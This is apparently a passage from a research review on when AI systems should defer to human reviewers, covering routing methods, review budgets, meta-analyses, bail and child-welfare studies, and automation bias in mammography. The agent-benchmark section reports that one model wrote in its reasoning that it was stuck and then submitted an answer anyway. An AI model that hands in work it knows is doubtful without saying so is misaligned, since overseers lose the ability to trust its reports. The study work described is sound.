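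In the same paper, Mozannar and Sontag tested systems that flag hateful or offensive tweets, and measured how much more often they wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert. When the separate models divided the tweets between the classifier and the expert, the gap rose to 0.449. A division of cases that keeps overall accuracy high can therefore treat one group worse than either the classifier or the expert would alone.

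### Keeping the AI fixed

Two-stage methods leave the classifier as it is and train only the rejector. A company that buys its AI from a supplier usually has to use a two-stage method, because it cannot retrain the model. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) covers both two-stage methods and methods that train the classifier and rejector together, for systems that can choose among several experts, who may be people or other models.

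Alves and colleagues prefer two stages even when retraining is possible. Joint training leaves the AI weakest on exactly the cases that people normally take, and someone may be on holiday when those cases arrive. A simulation by Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, shows how large the gain and the danger can be. They measured the average squared error of predictions on 72 artificial cases with simulated experts:

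| Model | Who gets which cases | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for every case | Model takes all | 0.0053 |
| Trained for every case | Best division for this model | 0.0020 |
| Trained together with the division | Best division for this model | 0.0009 |
| Trained together with the division | Best division for the other model | 0.0031 |

Joint training more than halved the error, but only when the right cases went to people. When the cases were divided differently, the jointly trained model did worse than the ordinary one. Review budgets change from week to week, so a fixed general-purpose model may be safer for most operators.

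### Deferring within a budget

The optimal rule so far hands over every case on which the person is expected to do at least as well as the AI, which may be far too many. Okati and colleagues proved what to do when people can take at most a share b of the cases. For any given model, the best rule hands over a case when

expected loss if the AI decides − expected loss if the person decides > t.

The cutoff t is zero if people have time for all the cases where they would do better. Otherwise it rises until the number of cases above it fits the budget. In case 1 the difference is 0.40 − 0.45 = −0.05, and in case 2 it is 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10. In a third case, the AI is 70 percent likely to be right and the person 90 percent, so the difference is 0.20. If the person has time for only one case, it should be the third, even though the AI is less certain about the first. Raghu and colleagues' triage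 score gives the same order in reverse.

The person's expected loss has to account for disagreement among the people who might get the case. Suppose the correct value is 6 and two experts would answer 4 and 8. Their average answer is correct, but whichever expert gets the case will be off by 2. Okati and colleagues proved that using the average answer instead of the spread of answers gives a biased estimate of the system's error.

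Their training method ranks the training cases by the AI's loss minus the person's loss, assigns the top share b to people, retrains the AI on the rest, and repeats. Neither loss is known in advance for a new case, so a second model learns from the final division to predict which cases should go to people.

Okati and colleagues tested the method on 24,783 tweets, each labelled by three to five crowdworkers, and on 10,000 pictures of galaxies with at least 30 labels each. The method had the lowest error at every budget they tried, ahead of Mozannar and Sontag's method and Raghu and colleagues' score. The labels came from real people, but the label most of them chose was also treated as the correct answer. This favours the humans in the comparison, since a typical labeller will agree with the majority even where the majority is wrong.

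### Deciding alone and reviewing are different tasks

Ranking cases by the difference between the AI's and the person's expected loss is a form of benefit ranking. But it uses the harm expected when the person decides alone, whereas the review effect uses the harm expected after they have seen the AI's output.

The two can point in opposite directions. In this invented example, the AI is right 80 percent of the time and all errors are equally harmful:

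| | Right when deciding alone | Catch rate | False corrections | Right after review | Gain from handover | Gain from review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 85% | 10% | 2% | 80.4% | +5 points | +0.4 points |
| Ben | 70% | 50% | 5% | 86% | −10 points | +6 points |

Suppose Ana and Ben review an AI's answers. Ana is better than the AI at solving the cases herself, but she accepts nearly every answer it proposes. Ben would often fail to find the answer on his own, but he can recognise half of the AI's wrong answers, perhaps by opening the cited source. A system trained on how well each of them solves cases alone would send cases to Ana and none to Ben, when it should send cases for review to Ben and none to Ana. Staff review may therefore improve an AI's output even when the AI outperforms everyone in the organisation, which matters more as AI systems improve.

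The experiments described so far cannot show how people behave when a system sends them a case. Mozannar and Sontag simulated their experts or drew answers from crowdworkers' records, Okati and colleagues also used such records, and Raghu and colleagues used grades that doctors had given independently. Raghu and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they also assumed simple ways of combining the doctors' grades with the algorithm's, but these were arithmetic combinations that did not account for how doctors might respond to reading the algorithm's answer.

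In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) had people judge whether an animal appeared in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. Their system handed a photograph to a person when the AI's score fell between two cutoffs, which they chose by trying many pairs on photographs that people had already labelled. On those photographs, a single person was right 96.1 percent of the time and the AI 97.2 percent. A perfect choice between the person's answer and the AI's for each photograph would have been right 99.4 percent of the time. They set the system to hand over 1 percent of photographs.

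Each participant then judged 80 of the photographs the system would hand over, 20 in each of four conditions. Participants saw no message, a message that the AI had deferred, the AI's prediction, or both. What they saw made a significant difference, and learning that the AI had deferred, without seeing its prediction, helped them most.

That finding probably depends on the choice of photographs. Bondi and colleagues balanced the set so that the AI was right on half of them, which made its predictions no better than chance. Hiding an AI's answer takes away useful information when the AI is right 95 percent of the time, and makes more sense for the small group of cases where its accuracy is close to chance.

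Telling people that the AI has withheld a prediction can also do harm. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias* (2025) studied clinicians working with a system that withholds predictions likely to mislead them. Withholding partly offset the damage that inaccurate predictions did to treatment decisions. But clinicians who knew that the AI had abstained made significantly more false negative errors, missing something that was there. One possible explanation is that they took the abstention as a sign that nothing was wrong.

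An operator who wants to estimate the review effect should therefore measure how people perform under the conditions in which they will review, with the same screen, message and access to the AI's output. Records of how they perform alone are a reasonable starting point only if the AI's answer stays hidden until they have given their own.

### Several experts with limited time

In a team, the system also has to choose who gets each case. Sending every case to the person most likely to be right soon overloads the best people, and passing the overflow to whoever is next best can waste people's skills. Suppose Carla has a 95 percent chance of being right on the first case and 90 percent on the second, Dev has 90 percent and 60 percent, and each has time for one. If Carla takes the first case, where she is most likely to be right, Dev gets the second, and together they get 1.55 cases right on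 average. If they swap, they get 1.80.

Alves and colleagues built a system that assigns a whole batch of cases at once. It combines a classifier, a model of the team's accuracy, and a solver that looks for the assignment with the highest expected number of correct decisions, without exceeding anyone's limit. The system applies the limits only when it assigns a batch, so a manager can change them each morning without retraining anything. The classifier and the accuracy model are trained to give more weight to cases where a mistake is more serious.

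Training the model of the team requires only one person's answer for each past case. The model uses the case's features and the person's identity to predict whether that person will be right. Because it learns from everyone's answers together, it can use patterns across the team to estimate whether someone with a short record will be right.

They tested it on fraud alerts for applications to open a bank account. The applications were artificial but based on anonymized real ones, and about 1.1 percent were fraudulent. A first model raised alerts, and nine analysts and a classifier shared them out in roughly equal numbers. In the main setting, with the fewer alerts of the two rates they tried, the average cost of errors per 100 alerts was:

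| Who decides | Cost |
|---|---|
| Reject every application that raised an alert | 4.79 |
| Classifier alone | 4.58 |
| Random assignment | 4.0 |
| Most accurate available expert, one case at a time | 3.63 |
| Best assignment of the whole batch | 3.4 |

The new method cut costs by an average of 8.4 percent across six settings with different alert rates and costs. It was clearly better than the alternatives in five. In the sixth, where wrongly rejecting an honest customer cost very little, it did no better than random assignment, and the models of expert accuracy did worse than chance at ranking the experts' decisions.

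All nine analysts were simulated. Alves and colleagues generated their mistakes with a formula that tied the chance of an error to features of the application and the first model's score, a pattern that a model of expert accuracy can learn. Each simulated analyst supplied about 2,900 past decisions. Real analysts may err for reasons the data don't capture, and their accuracy can drift or fall when they are tired. The study shows that the assignment method works if expert errors are predictable, but not whether real analysts' errors are predictable.

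Alves and colleagues also point out that an excellent analyst who receives the hardest cases will make more mistakes than before and may look worse in a performance review than a colleague with easy ones. They suggest regularly giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and provide fresh data for retraining, much as randomized review does.

### Where the human answers come from

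All of these methods need a record of how people did, and collecting it takes up the time the system is meant to save. Mozannar and Sontag tried to make do with a small record. In the experiment with crowdworkers' answers, they had the expert's answer for only 5,000 pictures. Another 50,000 had a correct label but no expert answer. They trained a model on the 5,000 to predict where the expert would be wrong, used its predictions for the 50,000, and then trained the full system on both sets. The loss depends only on whether the expert is right, so they didn't need to predict what the expert would say, which is harder.

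Many organisations have years of logged human decisions, often about actions, which have no correct label. Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a lender that records the interest rate it offered and the resulting profit, but never learns what a different rate would have earned. They train a policy that chooses actions and a router that sends each case to the policy or to a person.

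The log makes it much easier to estimate people's results than the AI's. If people keep making decisions as before, their expected result on a type of case is the average result in the log. The AI's result has to be estimated from the cases in which a person took the action the AI would take. If people offered a 12 percent rate on a quarter of similar loans, each of those loans counts four times in the estimate for an AI that would always offer 12 percent. Where people always took the same action, the log contains no information about the other actions. Gao and colleagues suggest that in some fields such unanimity is a sign of expertise, and they use it to make the system more reliable. They also send people the cases that are unlike any in the log.

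Hidden information distorts only the AI's side of the comparison. In Gao and Yin's example of two drugs, the doctors' bedside knowledge made the drug that was better for the average patient look even better in the records than it was. That knowledge is also why the doctors are worth consulting. Gao and Yin's worst-case method can set a different limit on hidden information for each human decision-maker, because a doctor who spends an hour with a patient learns more that isn't in the record than one who reads a scan. They also advise checking that the finished system beats both the people alone and the AI alone under these pessimistic assumptions.

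*When to Act and When to Ask* combines this caution with Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate loss. In place of labels, it uses a causal model to estimate the loss from each action and from deferring, allowing for limited hidden confounding. Its experiments used synthetic and partly synthetic data. As described above, a log from before the AI was introduced is limited because it records decisions people made without seeing an AI's output.

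### Deciding which answers can skip review

Systems built on language models often have no reliable probability of being correct to compare with a person's. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, study a common design in which one model writes an answer and a second model scores it. If the score is too low, the first model tries again, up to a set number of rounds. Answers that pass go out without human review. If no answer passes, the task goes to an expert.

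The operator can choose the passing score and the number of rounds. Allowing more rounds or accepting lower scores releases more answers. However, a higher passing score does not always mean fewer errors among the released answers, so the scores alone cannot tell the operator which setting is safe. Cho and Sun have experts check a sample of the answers that each setting would release. If R answers contain B errors and the operator tolerates an error rate of α, they calculate

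P(a binomial count with R trials and rate α is at most B).

A small p-value means that so few errors would be unlikely if the true error rate were α or higher. With α at 5 percent, 59 checked answers without an error are enough to approve a single setting at the usual significance level. An operator that tries 20 settings has to allow for the chance that one of them looks good by luck, so the first setting approved would need about 117 checked answers without an error.

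Cho and Sun applied this to questions about financial reports, with a 5 percent tolerance. As expert checks accumulated, the share of questions the AI could answer without review rose from 2.5 to 24.2 percent on average, and about 1.2 percent of the released answers were wrong. Simple rules that released answers with consistently high scores either exceeded the tolerance or released at most 1.3 percent of the answers.

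This method is closer to Chow's classifier than to learning to defer. It treats the expert's judgment as correct, so it has no term for expert mistakes, and the quality limit determines how many tasks are left for people. Three quarters of the questions still went to experts. An operator without enough expert time for that many would need a second rule to choose among them, and the review effect would be the natural one to use.

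### Agents that ask for help

An AI agent, which carries out a task over many steps, can also decide when to involve a person. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested how well four models from early 2026 did this. They took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or garbled three to five essential pieces of information in each. For example, they left "quick" undefined in a request to count "quick pit stops". The agent could put questions to a language model that played the person, but got the missing information only if a question addressed one of the gaps.

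The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved at least once in three attempts, and the share of gaps it asked about:

| Model | Database tasks, everything given | Database tasks, had to ask | Gaps found | Programming tasks, everything given | Programming tasks, had to ask | Gaps found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 67% | 2% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 67% | 1% | 27% |
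| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 69% | 9% | 35% |

The fall in solved tasks makes the models look worse at asking than they were, because missing one gap was enough to fail a task. An agent that finds each gap 61 percent of the time will find all four gaps in a task in about 14 percent of attempts. Given three attempts at each task, it will find all four at least once on about 36 percent of tasks. That is close to what Claude Opus 4.6 achieved on the database tasks. The share of gaps found is the better measure of judgment, and even the best model missed about four in ten.

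The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models seldom detected that anything was missing, so they proceeded on a wrong assumption. Gemini asked many vague questions on the database tasks. Claude often wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway. An operator might be able to use such reasoning as a signal for review, but this would not help with an agent that is confidently wrong.

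When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 see only the request and not the database, the share of gaps it found fell from 61 to 11 percent. Most gaps became visible only after work began, so a routing rule applied to a request before the agent starts would miss them too.

Agents can learn to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3 32B by rewarding each question that addressed a gap, penalizing irrelevant or repeated ones, and adding a bonus for the share of gaps found. After training, the model found more gaps, asked fewer useless questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa.

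The simulated person in this benchmark always knew the answer, so the test measures only whether an agent notices that it needs help. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent can tell how much help a particular person would be. It used a maze in which an agent and a person each had a piece, and either piece could reach the goal. On each turn the agent chose whose piece to move. GPT 5.6 Sol, Command A+ and Qwen 3.8 27B, which could solve the mazes almost perfectly on their own, moved their own piece first in nearly every game where the person had no shorter route. When the person's route was shorter, they gave the person the first move in 78 to 83 percent of games.

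Command R, which solved only 22 percent of the mazes alone, involved the person on 60 to 65 percent of turns regardless of whose route was shorter. It would look like the most cooperative of the four agents if we measured cooperation by how often an agent asks for help. Only four people took part, and all of them had co-written the study. The agents could also work out the person's advantage from the map, whereas an agent would have to learn a reviewer's catch rate from records of earlier reviews.

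## How often human reviewers improve on the AI

Experiments on people and AI can measure how well people do alone, how well the AI does alone, and how well people do when they see the AI's output. The review effect is the difference between the last two. Many studies instead compare people with and without AI help. That comparison shows whether the AI helps people, but an operator who already has the AI needs to know whether adding a reviewer improves the results.

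The two comparisons can disagree. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. Two of the tasks gave these results:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Gain over the person | Gain over the AI |
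|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +17 points |

Adding a person to the AI lowered accuracy on hotel reviews and raised it a great deal on birds, even though the AI seems more useful for hotel reviews than for birds when compared with people working alone.

The figures also limit the possible rates of catches and false corrections. The AI got 27 percent of the birds wrong, so a gain of 17 points means participants corrected at least 63 percent of its errors. On hotel reviews, they must have changed at least 5 percent of its correct answers to wrong ones, and more if they also caught some errors. For example, if they caught 40 percent of the errors, they changed 20 percent of the correct answers to wrong ones.

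### What the experiments show on average

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. People with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (95 percent interval from 0.07 to 0.39).

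Neither average measures the review effect. The closest figure comes from experiments in which the AI alone did better than people alone, where adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI. Where people alone did better than the AI, people and AI together beat people alone by 0.46, and so beat the AI by even more. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That would also explain the bird and hotel results.

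Results also differed by type of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did better by 0.19, but only 34 results came from such tasks and the gain could be due to chance. The difference between the two types was statistically significant. A reviewer who can only approve or block an output is choosing between options, so the more encouraging result applies mainly to reviewers who can rewrite the output.

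*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022 and 2023. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found a loss again when it repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but did worse than the better of people or AI alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outlying experiments.

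That second comparison rests on only 171 results, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. More than nine-tenths of the results therefore can't show whether a reviewer improves on the AI. The comparison also makes it hard for the combination of person and AI to come out ahead. Even if people and AI are equally good, one will score higher by chance in any given experiment, and the combination has to beat that higher score.

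Even when review lowers accuracy on average, it can still improve some outputs. Suppose review raises accuracy by 5 points on a fifth of an AI's outputs and lowers it by 2 points on the rest. Reviewing everything would lower overall accuracy by 0.6 points, but reviewing only that fifth would raise it by 1 point. Results varied widely between experiments in both analyses, so the average is a poor guide to any particular use.

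*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports a more positive result, that people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. People improved by 24 percentage points when working with GPT-4o instead of alone, and by 16 with Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. The large gap between the two models shrank when people worked with them, which suggests that people contributed more to the weaker one. They also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone. The paper's explanation is that people actively questioned the AI and checked for errors, which reviewers can do only if they have time and a way to question the model. Both models date from 2024, and those in use by late 2026 make fewer errors for people to correct.

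### Judges who overrule a risk score

When a human overrides an algorithm, the outcome of the rejected decision is usually unknown, a problem called selective labels. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, worked around this problem for bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judge saw the recommendation and made the decision. Between October 2016 and March 2020, 62 judges decided 37,855 cases. They overruled 18 percent of all recommendations, including 12 percent of those to release and 54 percent of those to detain.

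Cases reached judges more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score. Angelova and colleagues could therefore use the trend across judges to estimate the missing outcomes. They then estimated how much misconduct would have occurred if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as each judge did. Keeping that share equal matters because releasing fewer people can reduce misconduct even if the judge is no better at predicting it.

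On average, the judges' decisions raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points compared with the algorithm. About 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. Sixty-nine percent of judges did worse than if they had picked at random whom to release.

One comparison suggests that many overrides went badly because judges detained the wrong people. The misconduct rate was 15.9 percent among the defendants whom judges released, and the researchers estimated that it would have been 14.7 percent if judges had released everyone. Since judges released 83 percent of defendants, these figures imply that about 9 percent of those they detained would have committed misconduct if released, though this estimate is very imprecise.

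Even after weighting each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, Angelova and colleagues found that 91 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. They used these weights because judges might accept more misconduct overall to prevent the worst crimes.

The better judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the others, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar records. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues trained models to imitate each group's decisions using only the information available to the algorithm, and the two groups' models performed almost identically. The better judges outperformed their model, so they probably gained something from the extra information. The other judges did worse than theirs, as if the extra information had only added noise.

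Some of that noise is visible in the records. The weaker judges were less likely than the better ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. After a defendant in an unrelated case was arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, while the better judges' rate showed no clear change. In a survey about setting money bail, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the weaker ones put more on demographic factors such as race.

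Much of this information counted as private only because the algorithm didn't use it. Judges read it in a report before the hearing and generally made up their minds from that report. An operator in a similar position could also give the useful facts to the algorithm, which would improve its decisions but leave the reviewer with less to add.

The study also shows how hard it is to identify good reviewers. Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict which judges did better, though former police officers were less likely to be among them. Judges' past performance did predict their later performance, with a correlation of 0.64 between the first and second halves of their cases after allowing for noise. But even the average of about 600 cases per judge was generally too few to measure an individual judge's performance reliably.

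### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see whether people notice when an algorithm is wrong. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A tool shows them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on records of the family's past contact with public services. For some of the highest-risk cases, a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The fault sometimes made the tool read items in those records as zero and display the wrong score.

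De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that workers saw with those they should have seen. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. They had information from the call that the tool lacked, and they could look up many of the records behind the score, so they could see a family history that the tool had missed. Workers could tell the difference even though most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly so.

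Gaube and colleagues say that catching errors depends on how detectable they are, how capable the overseer is, and whether the overseer can act on them. The hotline was favourable on all three counts. Missing records are probably easier to notice than a mistake in how an algorithm weighs correct records, so a language model's subtle reasoning errors could be much harder to catch.

For review to help, workers must overrule wrong scores at a higher rate than right ones, but that isn't enough. Suppose a tool gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and workers overrule 40 percent of its wrong recommendations and 20 percent of its right ones. They would correct 40 decisions and make 180 correct ones wrong. The hotline workers may have done far better, and overruling a correct score was not always a mistake, since they also had to consider factors such as recent investigations. But we can't work out how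 much harm they prevented just from knowing that they could recognise errors.

The catch rate can also depend on the direction of the error. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations that contained human errors. For violent offences, the judges tended to follow mistakenly lenient recommendations but discounted mistakenly harsh ones. An operator that measured a single catch rate would miss this difference and might send reviewers the errors they are most likely to accept.

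### What the reviewer knows that the AI does not

Radiologists face a different difficulty, because they and the AI often look at the same image. In an experiment published in 2023, Agarwal and colleagues gave AI predictions to professional radiologists. According to Angelova and colleagues, the predictions did not make correct decisions more likely on average unless the radiologists also had contextual information. The experiment compared radiologists with and without AI, so it did not measure the review effect. But radiologists who combine the AI's predictions with their own judgment badly would also add less as reviewers.

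*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* turns this into a theory. It shows that the benefit of giving someone AI help equals the value of what the AI adds to their knowledge, minus a penalty for using it badly. The same definitions give a version for reviewers:

review effect = value of what the reviewer adds to the AI's information − penalty for misuse.

The first term is the value of the reviewer's information, which is never negative. The penalty is the extra loss when the reviewer doesn't make the best use of that information. A negative review effect therefore means that the penalty is larger than the value of the information.

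The paper focuses on one kind of misuse, correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping evidence as if it were independent. If a radiologist and an AI both suspect pneumonia because of the same shadow on an X-ray, the AI's agreement adds little. A radiologist who treats that agreement as independent confirmation counts the shadow twice.

Truly independent evidence can be very valuable. In one of the paper's examples, a disease affects 0.1 percent of patients, and the doctor and the AI each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people. When only one of them has assessed a patient, a flag means a 6.5 percent chance of illness. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the chance is 83 percent. A reviewer can therefore help by overruling the AI or by confirming an output that would not justify action on its own.

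To study what happens as AI improves, the paper treats knowledge as many small pieces of evidence. Let τ_H be the amount the person has, τ_A the amount the AI has and τ₀ the amount of background knowledge they share. Let λ be the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If the task is to estimate a number, the expected squared errors are

AI alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_A)

AI with a reviewer who double-counts: 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

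With τ₀ and τ_H both set to 1 and λ to 0.25, these formulas give:

| AI's evidence, relative to the reviewer's | Share of the reviewer's evidence the AI lacks | Value the reviewer adds | Penalty | Review effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 75% | 0.115 | 0.004 | +0.111 |
| Twice as much | 50% | 0.029 | 0.008 | +0.021 |
| Three times | 25% | 0.005 | 0.015 | −0.010 |
| Four times | 0% | 0 | 0.022 | −0.022 |

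For comparison, a guess from background knowledge alone has an expected squared error of 1. Review stops helping once the AI has about 2.6 times as much evidence as the reviewer, even though the reviewer still knows things the AI does not.

The table keeps λ fixed because the paper argues that it stays roughly stable within a field as long as AI systems draw on the same sources. As the AI gathers more evidence from those sources, it picks up more of what the reviewer knows. Reviewers would keep some of their advantage in fields where they rely on information that never reaches the AI, such as a patient's appearance at the bedside, though new sensors or fuller records could remove that advantage.

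Operators can also use independent knowledge by collecting separate judgments and combining them. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses for more than 2,100 written cases. Groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than either alone, because their errors differed and partly cancelled out. With this approach, reviewers do not have to decide how far to trust the AI. An operator could ask them to answer before they see the AI's output and then combine the answers by a fixed rule, though this would usually take more time than checking the output.

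### What happens as the AI improves

As AI models improve, reviewers have fewer errors to correct and more good answers to spoil. Ben, the invented reviewer from the earlier example, catches half of the AI's errors and spoils 5 percent of its good answers. If the AI is right 80 percent of the time, he raises accuracy by 6 points. At about 91 percent he makes no net difference, and at 95 percent he lowers accuracy by about 2 points. He would improve on the AI at 95 percent only if he spoiled fewer than 2.6 percent of its good answers.

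If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a false correction, Ben still helps until the AI is right about 99 percent of the time. But his catch rate probably wouldn't stay at 50 percent as the AI improves, because the errors that remain may be the hardest to see. He might also overrule the AI less often as he learns to trust it, so he would make fewer false corrections but also catch fewer errors.

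The bail study offers limited evidence of this. Angelova and colleagues also compared the judges with a more advanced machine-learning model, which would have reduced misconduct by a further 0.4 percentage points at the same release rates. With this model, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90 to 95 percent, a change within the margin of error. The judges never saw the better model's predictions, and they might have decided differently if they had.

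The Bayesian paper concludes that AI alone will eventually do best if people don't get better at using its output. This conclusion applies to averages across a task. Even when review makes results worse on average, some outputs may depend on facts that only a person can obtain, and a benefit ranking is meant to find those outputs. The reviewer doesn't need to know the facts beforehand, since someone who can phone a customer or open a confidential file may learn something the AI couldn't have known, but only if the review budget leaves time for it.

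### Signs that a reviewer will help

Across experiments, the best-supported sign that reviewers will improve on the AI is that people do the task better than the AI when working alone. This may be partly because a weak AI leaves more errors to correct. But the AI was equally accurate on birds and hotel reviews, and people helped with only one of them. As the example of Ana and Ben showed, solo accuracy doesn't always predict catch rate, so an operator should measure the catch rate directly if it can.

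Both the Bayesian theory and the study of judges suggest that reviewers are also more likely to improve on the AI when they have relevant information it lacks. Extra information alone isn't enough, since the weaker judges had it too. An operator could ask reviewers to record the fact behind each override and later check whether overrides based on that kind of fact turned out well. This would help separate useful knowledge from habits such as distrusting people who have no telephone number.

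Reviewers may need to find out how their decisions turned out to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most of the research overlooked features that help people learn. Studies that told participants about outcomes had somewhat better results. The paper calls this finding tentative, and only experiments that vary feedback directly could show that feedback caused the better results.

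The evidence is mixed on whether explanations from the AI help reviewers spot mistakes. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor showing how confident the AI was made a significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but an operator deciding whether to add a reviewer needs a comparison with the AI alone. The reanalysis may partly explain the mixed evidence, since it found that explanations were associated with good results when participants also received feedback and with poor results when they did not.

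Seniority and professional status are also weak guides to which reviewers improve on the AI. Experience did not predict which judges did better, and the type of participant made no significant difference to the 2024 results. Override rates alone are not much help either, since the better and weaker judges had similar rates. However, Angelova and colleagues cite a hiring study in which managers who more often overruled an algorithm made worse hires, so a high rate may be a reason to look more closely.

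Dividing a task between people and AI looks more promising. In the 2026 analysis, experiments that gave them separate parts of a task had better results, even when compared with the better of the two working alone. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to tell whether this helps. The 2026 finding is exploratory because Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features without correcting for the number of tests.

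What reviewers see also affects how well they do, as the experiment with wildlife photographs showed. In *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) build this into their theory by jointly choosing whether to involve a person and what to show them. The effect of review then depends on how the output is presented. An output might be worth reviewing if the reviewer sees only a warning about its reliability, but not if they also see a confident answer.

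## Automation bias: when reviewers accept wrong outputs

Seeing an AI's confident answer can make a reviewer less likely to notice that it is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. A reviewer who accepts a wrong suggestion makes a commission error, for example by ordering a biopsy because an AI marked a harmless spot as suspicious. Missing an unflagged problem is an omission error, as when a doctor overlooks a tumour because the AI marked nothing.

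In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey trace both complacency and automation bias to attention. People who have several things to do at once give less attention to a task that a machine already handles, especially if the machine has been reliable. An AI's suggestion also directs reviewers' attention within a case, so they put less effort into finding or weighing evidence against it. This saves time whenever the AI is right, so reviewers get little warning that their checks have become shallow.

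Eye-tracking studies of radiologists support part of this account. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* compared how radiologists read mammograms with and without AI, using images from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, radiologists with AI support were better overall at telling cancer from healthy tissue, and they spent more time on the areas the AI flagged and less on the rest of the breast. This shift of attention can do harm when the AI fails to flag a cancer.

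Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) measured that harm in *Automation bias in action*. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme read 60 mammograms without AI, then read them again with it six weeks later. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had failed to flag. The median reader found 71 percent of these (about ten) when working alone and 39 percent (five or six) with the AI. The AI alone would have found none of them, so the readers still added something, but much less than they did without it.

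Taib and colleagues did not find the same damage from false alarms. On 14 images where the AI flagged something harmless, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. These images evidently looked suspicious to people too, and the AI's prompts included a score, which may have reassured readers when it was low. Every reader saw the images without AI first, so seeing them a second time could explain some of the change in either direction.

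### Radiologists and a simulated AI

The best-known experiment on commission errors gave much worse results. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that an AI had suggested a category for each image, but the researchers had supplied the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

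The first two columns of figures below come from the experiment. The last two follow from them if the same rates hold across the 40 test images, where the supposed AI alone was right 70 percent of the time.

| Experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong | Right overall | Change from the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% | −8 points |
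| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% | −6 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% | +1 point |

The most experienced radiologists corrected fewer than half of the AI's wrong suggestions, and the least experienced corrected a fifth. All three groups also changed about a fifth of the correct suggestions. At those rates, the most experienced radiologists would improve on the AI only if it were wrong more than 28 percent of the time.

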